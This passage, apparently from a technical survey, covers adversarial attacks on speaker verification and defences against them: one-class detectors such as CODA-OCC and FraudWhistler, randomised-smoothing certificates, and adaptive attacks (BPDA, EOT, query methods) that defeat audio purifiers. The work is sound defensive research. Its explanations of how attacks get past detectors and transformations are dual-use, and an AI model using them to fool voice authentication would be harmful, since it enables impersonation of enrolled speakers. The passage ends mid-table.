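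As printed, the objective can't set a useful radius. If 5% of the genuine recordings lie outside the sphere, raising $R^2$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the first term but takes only 0.005 off the second. Enlarging the sphere never lowers the objective, so the best radius leaves nearly every genuine recording outside, and the rule would flag them. The usual remedy is to divide the second term by a small number $\nu$. With $\nu = 0.05$, the reduction in the second term becomes 0.1, and the best sphere leaves about 5% of the training recordings outside. Wang and colleagues' published error rates use a separately chosen threshold on $d(x)$, so they don't depend on $R$.

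A second problem is that the network can collapse, mapping every recording to the same point. A sphere of radius zero then fits the training data and the objective is zero, but attacks and genuine speech are the same distance from the center, so the detector can't separate them. Designers have to restrict the network or leave it untrained to prevent this.

### One sphere per layer and two kinds of genuine audio

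Wang and colleagues' detector, CODA-OCC (contrastive domain-aligned one-class classification), takes its features from wav2vec 2.0, a network that learned to represent speech from unlabelled recordings. The network's early layers mostly represent acoustic properties, later layers represent speech sounds and then word meaning, and the last layers represent acoustic properties again. A perturbation might show in only some layers, so CODA-OCC fits a separate sphere for each layer.

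The contrastive part of the training pulls each layer's features towards that layer's centre and towards a common centre for genuine speech, while pushing the centres of different layers apart. This is meant to stop the training from erasing the differences between layers. Wang and colleagues describe the contrastive part in words and a diagram but give no formula for its loss.

*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support for looking at layers separately. It compares PGD attacks on speech recognition with harmless noise of the same strength, using local intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which features vary around a given point. Loud disturbances of either kind raised this measure. Faint harmless noise left it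 close to its value for clean speech, but equally faint attacks still raised it in the early layers of wav2vec 2.0 and a similar network, WavLM. However, these attacks targeted the same networks whose features the researchers measured. An attack on a speaker verification model does not need to disturb wav2vec 2.0, and may disturb it much less.

The other part of CODA-OCC, domain alignment, deals with differences among genuine recordings. Libri-Light consists of audiobooks, read steadily with little noise. VoxCeleb2 comes from YouTube and contains background noise and other voices. The training fits one sphere to each collection and minimises

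$$\mathcal{L}_S + \mathcal{L}_T + \|c_S - c_T\|^2 + \text{MMD}\big(\phi(x^S),\, \phi(x^T)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the sphere objective for Libri-Light and $\mathcal{L}_T$ the one for VoxCeleb2. The third term draws the two centres together. The last, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two sets of features differ as distributions, so reducing it makes the two collections look alike to the detector.

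Pooling the two collections without aligning them works much less well. A plain sphere trained on both had a detection EER of 30.7%, against 13.5% with alignment. A single sphere around two separate clusters also encloses the space between them, where attacks may lie. Removing only the term for the centres from the aligned version raised its EER to 16.7%, and removing only the term for the distributions raised it to 18.9%.

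### Genuine speech outside the sphere

To test the detector, Wang and colleagues built AdvSV 2.0, a dataset of 629,735 adversarial recordings totaling about 800 hours. They started from Libri-Light recordings of 5,669 speakers and ran PGD against four verification models, one at a time and in groups of three. They then played the results through three loudspeakers and recorded them on three phones. Some of the attacks also used a network that simulates playback.

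The detectors had to separate 547,264 adversarial recordings from about 124,000 genuine ones, half from Libri-Light and half from VoxCeleb2. The comparison includes a score-change detector that uses the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder and a ResNet verification model. The results are percentages.

| Detector | Detection EER | Genuine Libri-Light flagged | Genuine VoxCeleb2 flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
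| Score change with a vocoder | 19.8 | 5.2 | 17.3 | 30.0 |
| Plain sphere, trained on Libri-Light | 37.4 | 8.0 | 65.7 | 38.1 |
| With contrastive training | 18.1 | 2.9 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| With alignment to VoxCeleb2 | 13.5 | 5.0 | 20.9 | 14.0 |
| CODA-OCC (both) | 11.2 | 2.6 | 19.9 | 11.2 |

The two columns that Wang and colleagues label FAR give the share of genuine recordings that the detector wrongly flags. In speaker verification, FAR normally stands for false acceptance rate.

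The plain sphere was more likely to flag a genuine YouTube recording (65.7%) than an attack (61.9%), because it had learned what audiobooks sound like. Alignment helps a great deal, but CODA-OCC still flags about one in five genuine VoxCeleb2 recordings, even though it was trained on more than 120,000 recordings from that collection. The vocoder detector flags slightly fewer (17.3%). Its weakness is in the last column, which is understandable because only about half of the attacks in AdvSV 2.0 were computed using ResNet.

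If one attempt in 10,000 is an attack, CODA-OCC's overall false alarm rate of 11.3% means only about one alarm in 1,300 is real. On audiobook speech alone, about one in 290 would be real. The operator could move the threshold to reduce false alarms, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many attacks the detector would then catch.

Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, tested what moving the threshold achieves. Their detector looks for synthetic speech rather than perturbations, but it has the same problem with unfamiliar genuine audio. It trains no network, so it can't collapse. For each of four WavLM layers, it computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features of 2,580 genuine recordings, and then measures

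$$d(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

for the features $z$ of a new recording. This is the Mahalanobis distance. It counts a deviation as large only if genuine speech rarely varies that much in that direction, so the sphere becomes an ellipsoid. The detector averages the four distances after putting them on a common scale. Its threshold is the value that 1% of a separate set of genuine recordings exceed.

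On test recordings from the benchmark that supplied its training speech, the detector flagged 0.61% of genuine recordings and caught 60.07% of synthetic ones. On a later benchmark with different source material, different speech generators and lossy compression, it flagged 20.23% of genuine recordings and caught 74.81% of synthetic ones. Resetting the threshold with genuine audio from the later benchmark brought false alarms back to about 1%, but the detector then caught only about 1.5% of synthetic recordings. No threshold could correct this, because many genuine recordings in the later benchmark fit the model of genuine speech worse than most synthetic ones did.

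In a comparison by Niekurzak and colleagues, a one-class detector's equal error rate (EER) rose from 8.45% on the first benchmark to 22.12% on the second. The EER of a detector that used WavLM features but also trained on synthetic speech rose less, from 7.86% to 14.94%. This is the opposite of what is expected of one-class detectors, which should cope better with change because they have not learned the characteristics of particular attacks. A detector trained on attacks probably learns which differences between recordings to ignore, which it can't learn from genuine speech from a single source.

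An operator might also continually reset the threshold using incoming calls, without knowing which are attacks, but this gives attackers some influence over the threshold. In a simulation on the first benchmark, a threshold at the 99th percentile of incoming scores caught 70.7% of synthetic recordings when the incoming audio was all genuine, but only 17.2% when 5% of it was synthetic. A rule based on the median, which a few extreme scores hardly affect, still caught 62.3%.

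### Attack examples in model selection

A detector trained only on genuine speech may still rely on features learned from attack examples. *Trajectory Dynamics in Self-Supervised Learning Latent Space for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a one-class model that learns how the features of genuine speech change over time and flags recordings whose next frame it predicts badly. This last stage is trained only on genuine speech, but the network that supplies its features had already been trained on 18,000 hours of synthetic speech and more than 56,000 hours of genuine speech.

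Wang and colleagues may have used attack examples to choose CODA-OCC's model and threshold. They kept the version of the network with the lowest EER on a validation set, and took the threshold from the same set. Computing a detection EER requires attacks, but the validation data they list are all genuine, with 9,484 recordings from Libri-Light and 10,393 from VoxCeleb2. The test used 547,264 of the 629,735 recordings in AdvSV 2.0, so some of the other 82,471 may have served for validation. CODA-OCC also flags 11.3% of genuine test recordings and misses 11.2% of attacks, and a threshold set on genuine audio alone would balance the two so closely only by luck. The reported error rates therefore probably reflect a better-placed threshold than a defender without attack examples could find.

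The range of attacks was also narrow. Every attack in AdvSV 2.0 is a form of PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01 and at most 20 steps, and every one tries to get an impostor accepted. The dataset contains no Carlini–Wagner attacks, sparse attacks such as JSMA, or query attacks such as FAKEBOB. No one attacked the detector itself, either. PGD is a fairer test of CODA-OCC than of a detector trained on PGD, since CODA-OCC didn't use PGD examples to fit its spheres. But testing on PGD alone gives little idea of how performance varies across families of attacks, and Wang and colleagues leave other types of attack to future work.

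### Replay or perturbation

About 93% of the recordings in AdvSV 2.0 were played through a loudspeaker in a studio and re-recorded on a phone, but the genuine test recordings were not. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the studio playback, without detecting any adversarial perturbation.

The same group had already seen this happen with an earlier dataset and a simpler detector. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AdvSV*, rebuilt each recording with a conventional vocoder, subtracted the result from the original to remove most of the voice and the words, and gave the remainder to a one-class classifier. The detection EERs were as follows, in per cent:

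| Recordings to detect | Genuine recordings used for comparison | PGD on one model | PGD on three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed, then replayed | Not replayed | 3.49 | 3.20 |
| Perturbed, sent digitally | Not replayed | 66.73 | 69.83 |
| Perturbed, then replayed | Replayed | 33.53 | 34.61 |

The classifier also detected replayed recordings that contained no perturbation, with an EER of 6.66%. It did worse than chance when the attacks were delivered digitally, because it tended to rate perturbed recordings as more ordinary than genuine ones. When the classifier was trained on replayed genuine speech (last row), the EER depended heavily on the equipment. For PGD on one model, it was 2.27% with one combination of loudspeaker and phone and 65.13% with another.

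CODA-OCC is a stronger detector, and it may well respond to perturbations too. The published results don't show whether it does, because they include neither replayed genuine speech nor separate figures for digital attacks. CODA-OCC missed about 61,000 attacks in the test, more than the 45,352 digital attacks in AdvSV 2.0, so it could have missed every digital attack and still achieved the reported 11.2%.

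Digital perturbations should be hard for this kind of detector to catch. Genuine recordings differ in microphone, room, noise and compression, all of which can change the signal far more than a perturbation 30 decibels quieter than the speech. An attacker chooses the perturbation to have a large effect on the verification model's embedding, but it need not have a large effect on any other network's features. A detector that does not use the verification model therefore cannot measure the one effect that is sure to be large.

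### One-class boundaries around verification scores

A detector can use a verification model's scores and still train on genuine speech alone. Joshi and colleagues describe an earlier design that scores each recording with two verification models, one that the attacker knows and a more robust one that the attacker doesn't. A one-class classifier learns how much the two scores differ on genuine speech. An attack on the first model should then produce an unusual difference, unless it also fools the second.

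FraudWhistler, a 2024 detector by Wang and colleagues, needs only one verification model. It makes eight altered copies of each recording using six distortions: rounding the samples (at two strengths), adding white noise (also at two strengths), lossless compression at eight bits, simulated echo, deleting short stretches of sound and deleting bands of frequencies. The system scores each copy and subtracts the original recording's score. A one-class support vector machine then takes these differences, their mean, maximum, range and variance, and the gaps between the scores for the two strengths of the same distortion. It draws a flexible boundary around the values typical of genuine speech.

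The team trained the classifier on 700 genuine recordings but used attacks to choose the distortions. They tried 15 distortions on PGD examples, tuned each to separate those examples from genuine speech, and kept the six that were fast enough and still worked when the attacker took them into account.

The tests used 100 examples from each of five attacks: FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, one that hides the perturbation beneath louder sounds, and one that computes a single perturbation to add to any recording. In verification with ECAPA-TDNN, FraudWhistler flagged 87.8% of these examples. The attacks were digital, so the detector can't have relied on traces of playback. The headline figure of 98.7% is what the team calls robust accuracy, averaged over verification and two identification tasks. This measure also credits the system when an attack escapes detection but fails to fool the speaker model.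 In verification, about 61 of the 500 attacks escaped detection, and about 12 of those got the impostor accepted.

With the detector, the system correctly handled 94.33% of genuine recordings, compared with 99.67% without it, or about 17 errors in 300 recordings instead of one. The test conditions were favourable because the genuine training and test recordings came from the same ten people in the same collection of read English. The team also played attacks through a loudspeaker at various distances and noise levels, but reported only robust accuracy, which does not count false alarms. Unfamiliar audio can also cause false alarms in detectors that rely on score changes, as it did for the vocoder detector on VoxCeleb2.

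FraudWhistler is fairly easy to move between verification models. A classifier trained on ECAPA-TDNN's scores reached a robust accuracy above 94% on two other models without retraining, though one trained on the weakest model's scores stayed below 90% on all three. The reported extra running time of about 2% seems too low because it includes making the copies and classifying the results but not scoring eight more recordings.

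The 84% figure for an attacker who knows the detector is also a robust accuracy, and it is the worst case only if a person is also listening for attacks. The team increased the perturbation budget until 31 volunteers could spot the attacks as reliably as the system could stop them, and measured the accuracy at that point. With larger budgets more attacks succeed, and about 75% do when the signal-to-noise ratio falls just below 15 decibels.

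## Guarantees for every perturbation below a given size

The error rates under attack reported so far all come from running particular attacks, and a stronger attack might raise them. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the system's decision on a given recording. The proof does not depend on how the attacker finds the perturbation, so it covers FGSM, JSMA and algorithms not yet invented. The defender still has to choose the norm used to measure perturbations and the maximum size the proof should cover.

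Proving this directly for a neural network is hard. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and that general bounds on how fast a network's output can change tend to be very loose. Their method, randomised smoothing, instead certifies a new system that takes a majority vote of the network's outputs on many noisy copies of the input. It is similar to the noise defences described earlier, but it comes with a guarantee.

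### From a majority vote to a radius

Let $f$ be any classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ returns class A for a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies and no other class for more than a share $p_B$. Then $g$ returns A for every perturbation whose $\ell_2$ size is below

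$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the center of the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)=2.33$. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, a top share of 0.99 and a runner-up share of 0.01, the certified radius is about 0.023.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Fix a perturbation $\delta$ and consider every classifier that returns A for a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$. The one that does worst on copies of $x+\delta$ puts all its B answers as far as possible in the direction of $\delta$, because those points become more likely when the centre of the noise moves that way. Its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to $\delta$, at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. After the move, the share of A answers is

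$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other classifier with the same $p_A$ does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for all of them.

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it works for a network of any size or design. But $f$ has to answer consistently on noisy inputs, so Cohen and colleagues train it on them. They also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone, because the flat-boundary classifier fits the same two values and changes its answer just beyond $R$. Real networks are usually less fragile than this classifier, so a smoothed model may withstand much larger perturbations than anyone can prove.

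The guarantee is only that the decision stays the same, so a wrong decision can also be certified. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius $r$, which is the share of test inputs that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$.

A deployed system receives only the altered recording, but a guarantee computed around that recording can also cover the original. If the guarantee has a radius of 0.023 and the attacker changed the original by less than that, the original would have received the same decision.

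### How many noisy copies a certificate needs

Because $p_A$ can't be computed exactly for a neural network, Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They first use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 new ones to count how often $f$ returns that class. From this count they compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, set so that the certificate is wrong with probability at most $\alpha = 0.001$. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

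The sample size caps the radius. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is still only $\alpha^{1/n}$, which gives the following limits for $\alpha = 0.001$:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 50 | 0.871 | 1.13σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

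Averaging scores over ten copies gave most of the benefit against BIM, but with only ten copies practically nothing can be certified. Using many copies is also slow. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection, took 110 seconds.

Making a decision without computing a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds per photograph, but the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary photographs, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can force abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie. If the system treats an abstention as a rejection, this would not help an impostor, but it would help someone who wants to lock out the true speaker.

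### Certifying an embedding

Speaker models output an embedding, and the people who enrol are usually strangers to the network. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, adapted smoothing to this setting and believe they were the first to certify speaker recognition. They average the embeddings of the noisy copies, $g(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\varepsilon)]$, and pick the enrolled speaker whose centroid, the average embedding of that person's enrolment recordings, is closest. If $c_1$ is the closest centroid and $c_2$ the second closest, the certified radius is

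$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\phi), \qquad \phi = \frac{\langle g(x),\, c_1-c_2\rangle}{2\,\|c_1-c_2\|_2} + \frac12 .$$

$\phi$ replaces the vote share and equals one half when the averaged embedding is equally close to both speakers. Suppose the embedding has a dot product of 0.70 with the right speaker's centroid and 0.30 with the runner-up's, and the two centroids have a cosine of 0.40. Then $\phi$ is about 0.68, and noise of 0.01 gives a radius of about 0.005.

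Korzh and colleagues tested two models, ECAPA-TDNN and Pyannote, which works directly on the waveform. They enrolled 1,118 speakers from the VoxCeleb collections with five recordings each, and tested on three-second recordings of the 118 speakers in the VoxCeleb2 test set. They used noise of 0.01 and up to 100,000 noisy copies. Without noise, ECAPA-TDNN identified the right speaker 95.0% of the time and Pyannote 88.3%.

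The radii were published only as curves. At noise of 0.01, the curves extend to $\ell_2$ sizes of about 0.005, which suggests that few recordings had larger radii. A perturbation of that size is very small. Changing every sample of a three-second, 16-bit recording by one step, the smallest change the format allows, produces a perturbation of size 0.0067, which falls outside the guarantee.

At the same attack size, the method certified slightly more recordings than an earlier technique for embeddings. Ordinary smoothing, which counts votes among a fixed set of speakers, did much better. In the longer 2024 version of the paper, its curves extend to about 0.04, close to the limit of 0.038 that 100,000 copies allow. An average contains less information than a vote, because an averaged embedding that leans moderately towards the right speaker could come from copies that all lean moderately or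 from copies that disagree strongly. The bound has to allow for the second case.

The default settings weaken these certificates, but the problem is easy to fix. The procedure needs a correct confidence interval for the distance to every enrolled speaker, and Korzh and colleagues give its total error probability as at most $1-(1-\alpha)^{K+1}$ for $K$ speakers. With their defaults of $\alpha = 0.001$ and $K = 1{,}118$, that limit is 67%, which is far too high for a guarantee. Setting $\alpha$ to one in a million lowers it to about 0.1%. They found that $\alpha$ has little effect on the radii, so this change would probably shrink them only slightly.

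The theorem also accounts only for the second-closest speaker, who is not always the one an attacker can reach with the smallest perturbation. Suppose 51% of the noisy copies have exactly Alice's embedding and 49% have Bob's, at right angles to hers. Alice's sister is also enrolled, with a centroid almost identical to Alice's but slightly further from Bob's. The sister is second closest, and the formula gives a radius of about 0.67σ, but a perturbation just over 0.025σ can shift the majority to Bob. Computing the radius for every other enrolled speaker and taking the smallest would fix this. Centroids are rarely that close together, so the published radii may change little.

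### From identification to verification

Korzh and colleagues tested only identification, and state that their method cannot certify verification because it needs two centroids. Smoothing itself can certify verification, because once a customer has enrolled, the stored embedding and the threshold are fixed, and the verifier is a classifier with two classes, "accept" and "reject". The original theorem assumes nothing about the classifier or its training data, so it applies even if the network was trained on neither the customer's voice nor the impostor's. If the verifier rejects 99% of the noisy copies of an impostor's recording at noise of 0.01, no perturbation smaller than 0.023 can get that recording accepted by majority vote.

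A system that averages scores can have a certificate too. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that if $h$ is any function with values between 0 and 1 and $\hat h$ is its average under noise, then $\Phi^{-1}(\hat h)$ changes by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$. Rescaling the cosine score to that range gives, for an impostor with average score $\bar s$ below the threshold $\tau$,

$$R = \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{1+\tau}{2}\Big) - \Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{1+\bar s}{2}\Big)\right].$$

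With $\bar s = 0.10$, $\tau = 0.40$ and noise of 0.01, averaging the scores of a recording's noisy copies certifies a radius of only 0.004. If those copies all score between 0 and 0.20, every one of them votes to reject, and counting 100,000 votes certifies a radius of 0.038, more than nine times as large.

### Certified radii and the size of real attacks

Most attacks in the speaker literature limit the perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ norm, while these certificates use the $\ell_2$ norm. By conversion between the norms, an $\ell_2$ radius $R$ for a recording of $n$ samples guarantees protection against every $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget below $R/\sqrt{n}$.

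The $\ell_\infty$ limit of 30 in the 2026 purifier tests by Bai, Chen and colleagues is almost certainly measured in 16-bit audio steps. A change of 30 would not fit on the −1 to 1 scale, while 30 steps matches the reported signal-to-noise ratios if the speech was at an ordinary recording level. Over 64,000 samples, an attack within this limit can reach an $\ell_2$ size of (30 / 32,768) × √64,000 ≈ 0.23, about ten times the radius of 0.023.

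Joshi and colleagues tested budgets from 0.0001 to 0.2 on the −1 to 1 scale. The table compares these sizes for a four-second recording, with all certificates computed at a noise level of 0.01.

| Certificate or attack | $\ell_2$ size | 16-bit steps per sample, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate from embeddings, end of the published curves | 0.005 | 0.6 |
| Certificate when 99% of copies agree | 0.023 | 3.0 |
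| Largest certificate from 100,000 copies | 0.038 | 4.9 |
| Weakest attack of Joshi and colleagues | 0.025 | 3.3 |
| $\ell_2$ attack in the 2026 purifier tests | 0.20 | 25 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack in the 2026 purifier tests | 0.23 | 30 |
| FAKEBOB with a budget of 0.002 | 0.51 | 66 |

At the budget of the weakest attack in the table, BIM brought an undefended verification system's EER close to 50%. This perturbation is slightly too large for the smoothing certificate with 99% agreement, but the certificate could cover it if agreement were nearly perfect.

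Drawing more samples cannot extend the guarantee to the larger attacks. An attack of size 0.23 is 23 standard deviations of the noise, and certifying that distance would require the chance of a noisy copy disagreeing to be below one in $10^{117}$. The only practical way to certify a larger radius is to add more noise. Certifying 0.23 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 even if all 100,000 copies agree, and 0.1 if 99% agree.

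Verification models don't tolerate that much noise well. In the earlier tests of plain noise, a deviation of 0.05 raised ECAPA-TDNN's EER on genuine audio more than tenfold when the system scored one noisy copy. Voting over many copies should give better results, and so should training the network at that noise level. In experiments by Korzh and colleagues, smoothing at 0.01 raised ECAPA-TDNN's EER from 0.34% to 0.89% and Pyannote's from 1.17% to 1.40%. Noise of 0.05 gave larger radii and lower accuracy, but the plot for ECAPA-TDNN still ends at a radius of about 0.015.

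Image classifiers have the same trade-off even when developers train them for each noise level. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. The noise level that worked best for the larger radius cut ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

Longer recordings don't solve the problem either. Korzh and colleagues found that certified accuracy at a given radius rose with recording length, up to a point. But the $\ell_2$ norm of an attack with a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget also grows with length. Over 16 seconds, a change of 30 steps per sample has a norm of 0.46 rather than 0.23, while the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify stays at 0.038.

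The smoothed model may still resist attacks of this size. In tests with PGD, random noise and a universal perturbation, Korzh and colleagues found much higher accuracy than the certificates guaranteed. They warn that stronger attacks might lower the accuracy toward the certified level. For attacks of ordinary size, the defender therefore has to rely on tests with particular attacks.

### A radius in the waveform or in the features

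A certificate covers perturbations of whatever the noise was added to, which for audio could be the waveform, the acoustic features or the embedding. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) show that this choice can easily lead to misleading comparisons. They certified a small network on two tasks, recognising spoken keywords and recognising environmental sounds, with noise added either to the waveform or to the log-mel features (the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band).

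On environmental sounds with noise of 0.02, the network gave a correct answer with some certified radius for 68.42% of recordings when the noise was added to the features, and for 65.53% when it was added to the waveform. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures protection against changes to the features and the second against changes to the waveform. An attacker submits a waveform, and a small change to it can change the features a lot. If a frequency band is nearly silent, with an energy of 0.000001, faint noise can raise that energy to 0.00001. The natural logarithm of the energy then rises by 2.3, as much as if the energy of a loud band had increased tenfold. To turn a feature radius into a waveform radius, the defender would need a separate bound on how far any small change to the waveform can move the features.

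Even a waveform radius means little without the recording's volume. Park and colleagues scaled every recording to the same average power and then expressed each radius relative to the recording, as a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{cert}} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{R}.$$

At a noise level of σ = 0.0025, the median radius was 0.007996 on both tasks, but the ratio was 83.98 decibels for keywords and 90.97 for environmental sounds. A lower ratio is better because the certificate then covers louder perturbations. The difference of 7 decibels comes entirely from length, since the environmental recordings are five times as long. Both medians equal 3.20σ, the largest radius that the 10,000 copies in these tests could certify, so they reflect the sample size rather than the network's robustness.

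Their ratios imply a root-mean-square level of 1, whereas speech on the −1 to 1 scale is usually far quieter. In their tests, noise of 0.01 is therefore much fainter relative to the sound than it is in the speaker experiments, so the radii from the two papers are not comparable.

Processing the audio between adding noise and running the network also affects certification. When Park and colleagues clipped the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1, the share of keyword recordings with a correct, certified answer fell from 92.25% to 80.05% at the lowest noise level. Clipping changed the recordings more than 200 times as much as the noise did, probably because they were loud enough that it cut off much of the sound itself. The certificate is still valid after clipping, but it covers the clipping and the network together, so an operator whose live system processes audio differently from the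 certified one has no guarantee.

### Changes that no radius covers

Many changes that sound minor are far outside the ball. A four-second recording with a root-mean-square level of 0.05 has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 12.6, so turning the volume down by 1% changes it by 0.126, more than five times the radius of 0.023. Filtering the recording or replaying it through a loudspeaker usually changes it by much more. Other kinds of smoothing can certify robustness to some of these transformations, but each needs its own noise distribution and proof.

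Newly generated speech need not be close to any recording that the system would have judged correctly. If the verifier accepts a cloned voice, a certificate around the cloned recording guarantees only that the verifier will still accept it after small changes. Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that current certification methods do not help against deepfakes. They also point out that each certificate holds for only one recording, so a certified radius for one sentence from a customer guarantees nothing about the customer's next sentence.

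## Attackers who know the defence

An attacker may know how a defence works even if the defender built it without examples of attacks. Researchers often publish code for their defences, as Bai and colleagues did for PnP, so an attacker can download the same purifier that an operator installs.

Tests with attackers who don't know the defence show only that a perturbation computed for one system stops working when an unexpected step disturbs it. An attacker who expects the step can look for a perturbation that survives it, and these tests reveal little about whether one exists. Earlier papers had proposed five input transformations to protect speaker recognition and tested them against a few unaware attacks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues attacked the same transformations with knowledge of them and found that they became ineffective.

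### Computing an attack through a defence

The adaptive attacker keeps the same perturbation budget and changes the objective. With a purifier $R$ in front of the verification model, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\; k \cdot S\big(x_e,\, R(x+\delta)\big).$$

If $R$ is a mean filter or a low-pass filter, an attacker can differentiate through the filter and the model together and run PGD as before. Other defences make the gradient useless or unreliable.

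Rounding is the simplest case. The best rounding defence that Chen and colleagues found moves each sample to the nearest multiple of 512, on a scale where full volume is 32,768. Their perturbation budget of 0.002 allows each sample to change by about 65. A sample of 600 rounds to 512, and so does 665, so that change has no effect. A sample of 720 also rounds to 512, but 785 rounds to 1,024, so a change of 65 becomes a change of 512. The slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot use it to find which samples to push across a rounding boundary.

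Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker estimate gradients through a defence that contains a non-differentiable step, such as rounding. The attacker computes the score with the real rounding step, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced it. The usual replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This works well if the defence's output stays close to its input.

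Randomness causes a different problem, because a gradient computed for one random draw may not suit the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the attacker's loss over $R_{\text{EOT}}$ draws of the defence's randomness $r$:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathcal{L}(R_r(x+\delta))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{R_{\text{EOT}}}\sum_{i=1}^{R_{\text{EOT}}} \mathcal{L}\big(R_{r_i}(x+\delta)\big).$$

The random error in the averaged gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so 100 draws reduce it tenfold.

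An attacker without access to the model's internals can estimate the gradient from queries. FAKEBOB does this with natural evolution strategies (NES), and querying the defended system is enough to make it adaptive.

### What survived among 22 transformations

Chen and colleagues tested their 22 transformations on an i-vector system that identified which of ten enrolled speakers was talking. The system was 99.8% accurate on 1,000 genuine recordings. The transformations were seven filters and similar operations on the waveform, seven settings of standard audio compression, and eight versions of a new method that compresses the acoustic features.

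Most of the defences failed, some even against attacks that didn't account for them. Smoothing by averaging and low-pass filtering left accuracy at zero under a ten-step PGD attack of this kind. Rounding kept accuracy at 61.2% under the same attack, but BPDA bypassed it.

The results for compression depended on whether the bit rate could vary. MP3 and AAC, another common audio format, can use more bits for complicated passages or the same number throughout. With a variable rate, the output stays close to the input, so the identity function approximates the compression well. BPDA lowered accuracy under the $\ell_2$ Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack by 70.1 percentage points for AAC and 59.8 for MP3, with only slightly louder perturbations. With a constant rate, BPDA did not improve the attacks with a fixed budget. CW still succeeded against AAC, but the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 52.99 to 32.67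 decibels, so the perturbation was about ten times as large.

Chen and colleagues conclude that constant-rate compression resists BPDA, unlike the image defences that others had broken with the same method. But BPDA had little accuracy left to remove. Under the ten-step PGD attack, which did not account for the defence, accuracy was 17.4% with the best of the five constant-rate formats and zero with MP3. The identity function also approximates compression poorly, partly because compression shifts the sound slightly in time. Chen and colleagues suggest first aligning the uncompressed and compressed audio or using a better approximation, but leave both to future work.

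Query attacks gave the opposite ranking. When FAKEBOB's queries went through the defence, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 23.1% for constant-rate AAC but rose for the variable-rate versions of AAC and MP3. Chen and colleagues think a changing bit rate makes FAKEBOB's gradient estimates uninformative.

When an adaptive attack does worse than an unaware one, the adaptive attack is probably flawed, since an attacker can always use the unaware version instead. For example, with a budget of 0.002, adapting SirenAttack to the filter made it no more effective against four of the filters. With a budget of 0.02, adapting it reduced accuracy from 42.9% to zero for smoothing by averaging, and from 53.3% to zero for downsampling, which discards some samples and then restores the original rate.

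The two randomised methods, added noise and the best version of feature compression, worked better against black-box attackers than white-box ones. White-box attackers got past both by using EOT or aiming for a larger margin. The black-box attacks FAKEBOB and SirenAttack failed, probably because the randomness hid the small differences between query results that they rely on. This helps an operator who keeps the model secret, but the advantage may not last. Chen and colleagues note that NATTACK, another query method, which they did not test, has broken randomised image defences.

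### Feature compression with adversarial training

The new method, feature compression (FeCo), groups similar frames of acoustic features with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and replaces each group with its average. The best version keeps one frame for every five, so 400 frames become 80. K-means starts from randomly chosen frames, so the same recording can produce different groups each time.

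FeCo alone does not stop a white-box attacker. Chen and colleagues therefore built it, and several other transformations, into their speaker identification network and trained each version on ten-step PGD. The attackers knew about each defence, and averaged over 50 draws where it was random. Accuracy, in per cent:

| Defence | Genuine audio | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
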